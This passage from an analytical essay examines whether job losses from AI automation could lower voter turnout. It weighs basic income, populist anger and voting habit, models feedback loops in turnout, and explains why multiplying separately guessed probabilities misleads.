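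Secure incomes are a stronger reason to expect a smaller effect. In *Who Turns out to Vote?*, Bellettini, Berti Ceroni and colleagues (2026) used official records from a large Italian municipality and found that a large loss of income reduced turnout by 7.9 per cent among the poorest people and by 13.5 per cent among poor elderly people. Most elderly people are retired, so losing income seems to reduce voting even without a job loss. If a basic income prevented such losses, turnout might fall much less per displaced person than in past studies.

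The Italian study also found that a large rise in income increased turnout among the poor, whereas the American trial of $1,000 a month found no such effect. The trial is better evidence about the effect of extra money because it assigned payments at random. It did not test what happens when people lose money, so a basic income could still prevent a fall in turnout among people who would otherwise become poor.

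Free time is a weaker reason for optimism, because Americans mostly used it for other things in the Great Recession.

Anger could change the result most. Bellettini and colleagues found signs that the arrival of a populist party brought some poor people who had lost income back to the polls. Dolan (2025), in *Personal crises reduce voter turnout*, reports on research that linked job loss, eviction and financial distress to less voting in the United States. The same crises pushed some people into other forms of political action, especially when the crisis was itself a political issue. If job loss from AI became such an issue, turnout figures could exaggerate how far people had withdrawn from public life.

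These reasons do not simply cancel out. A country with a generous basic income and a party that campaigned on automation might see no fall, while a country with neither could see a larger fall than in the middle case. Much of the difference would come from politics, which we cannot predict from past studies of job loss.

### When one fall causes another

Lower turnout may itself reduce turnout further. Parties may stop campaigning in places where few people vote, for example, which gives residents even less reason to vote. If the first fall is d and each fall causes another that is r times as large, the total is:

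d + rd + r²d + … = d/(1 − r), as long as r is below 1

With a first fall of 1.5 points, as in the middle case, the total depends heavily on r:

| r | Total fall in turnout |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points |
| 0.2 | 1.9 points |
| 0.5 | 3 points |
| 0.8 | 7.5 points |
| 0.9 | 15 points |

If r is 1, turnout keeps falling by 1.5 points every round. If r is 1.2, each drop is larger than the last, and American turnout would fall from its 2024 level to zero by the thirteenth round, or in about half a century if each round lasted one presidential term. But r would probably shrink long before that, because the remaining voters would be the most committed and some party would see an advantage in winning back the others.

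A fall in turnout can also provoke a reaction, which makes r negative. If displaced people's absence leads to cuts in their benefits, and half of those who stopped voting return to vote in protest, r is −0.5. If the same ratio holds in each later round, the total fall is 1.0 point instead of 1.5.

Chugunova and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of r for television advertising. In places where robots lowered turnout by 0.5 percentage points, campaigns also spent less, and the drop in advertising might have lowered turnout by a further 0.1 points. If campaigns spent less only because they expected fewer people to vote, r is about 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. This feedback would be weak, but the estimate leaves out canvassing, unions and party branches.

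Habit may have a larger effect. *Habit Formation in Voting* (Fujiwara, Meng and Vogl, 2016) uses rain on the days of American presidential elections from 1952 to 2012 to estimate how turnout at one election affects turnout at the next, since rain keeps some people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. When rain lowered turnout by 1 percentage point, turnout at the next election was 0.6 to 1.0 points lower. A field experiment in *Voting may be habit-forming* (Gerber, Green and Shachar, 2003) suggests a smaller effect, with voting in one election raising a person's chance of voting in the next by 47 percentage points (an r of 0.47).

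If r is 0.6, the effect of one rainy election fades from 1 point of turnout at that election to 0.6 at the next and 0.36 at the one after. Permanent job loss would reduce turnout again at every election. If each new reduction were 1.5 points, turnout would be 1.5 points lower at the first election, 2.4 at the second and 2.9 at the third, and the fall would level off at 3.75 points. If r were 1.0, at the top of the range in the rain study, the fall would never level off.

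That upper figure is a poor guide to the distant future because other forces can easily outweigh habit, as when American turnout rose by 6.5 points in 2020. The panel estimates may also already include some of the habit effect, because people who were unemployed at one election had often been unemployed at the previous one. If so, multiplying the estimates by 2.5 would count some lost votes twice.

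### Why multiplying guessed probabilities misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of the withdrawal claim's five links gives the chance of the whole claim only if each one is the probability that a link holds given that the earlier ones do. People usually guess each link separately, so the product may be wrong. Five guesses of 50 per cent, for example, give about 3 per cent, which makes the danger look remote.

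Treating rapid AI progress and a fall in participation as independent can make the estimated chance of both far too low. The economists gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance. If it happened, they gave participation a 14.3 per cent chance of falling below 45 per cent, so the chance of both is 2 per cent (0.14 × 0.143). If, for illustration, participation had only a 1 per cent chance of falling that low under slower progress, its overall chance of doing so would be about 2.9 per cent. Multiplying the 14 per cent by this overall figure would give 0.4 per cent, a fifth of the right answer.

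With five links the error can be much larger. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI can do almost all work, in which case each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and that otherwise each link has a 10 per cent chance. Each link's average chance is then 24 per cent, and multiplying five of those gives 0.08 per cent. But if AI can do almost all work, all five links hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so the true chance is 20 per cent of that, or about 6.6 per cent, which is roughly eighty times as high.

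One link can also make another less likely, in which case multiplying their overall probabilities gives too high a figure. Mass displacement might reduce demoralization by making governments more likely to introduce a basic income, or by making unemployment less shameful. Suppose mass displacement and widespread demoralization each have a 50 per cent chance overall, but demoralization has only a 30 per cent chance if mass displacement occurs. The chance of both is then 15 per cent, while multiplying the overall probabilities would give 25 per cent.

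A better method is to describe a few possible worlds, such as full automation with a basic income and full automation without one, and then judge every link within each world. The results would still be guesses, but readers could see which assumptions about the other links each guess relies on.
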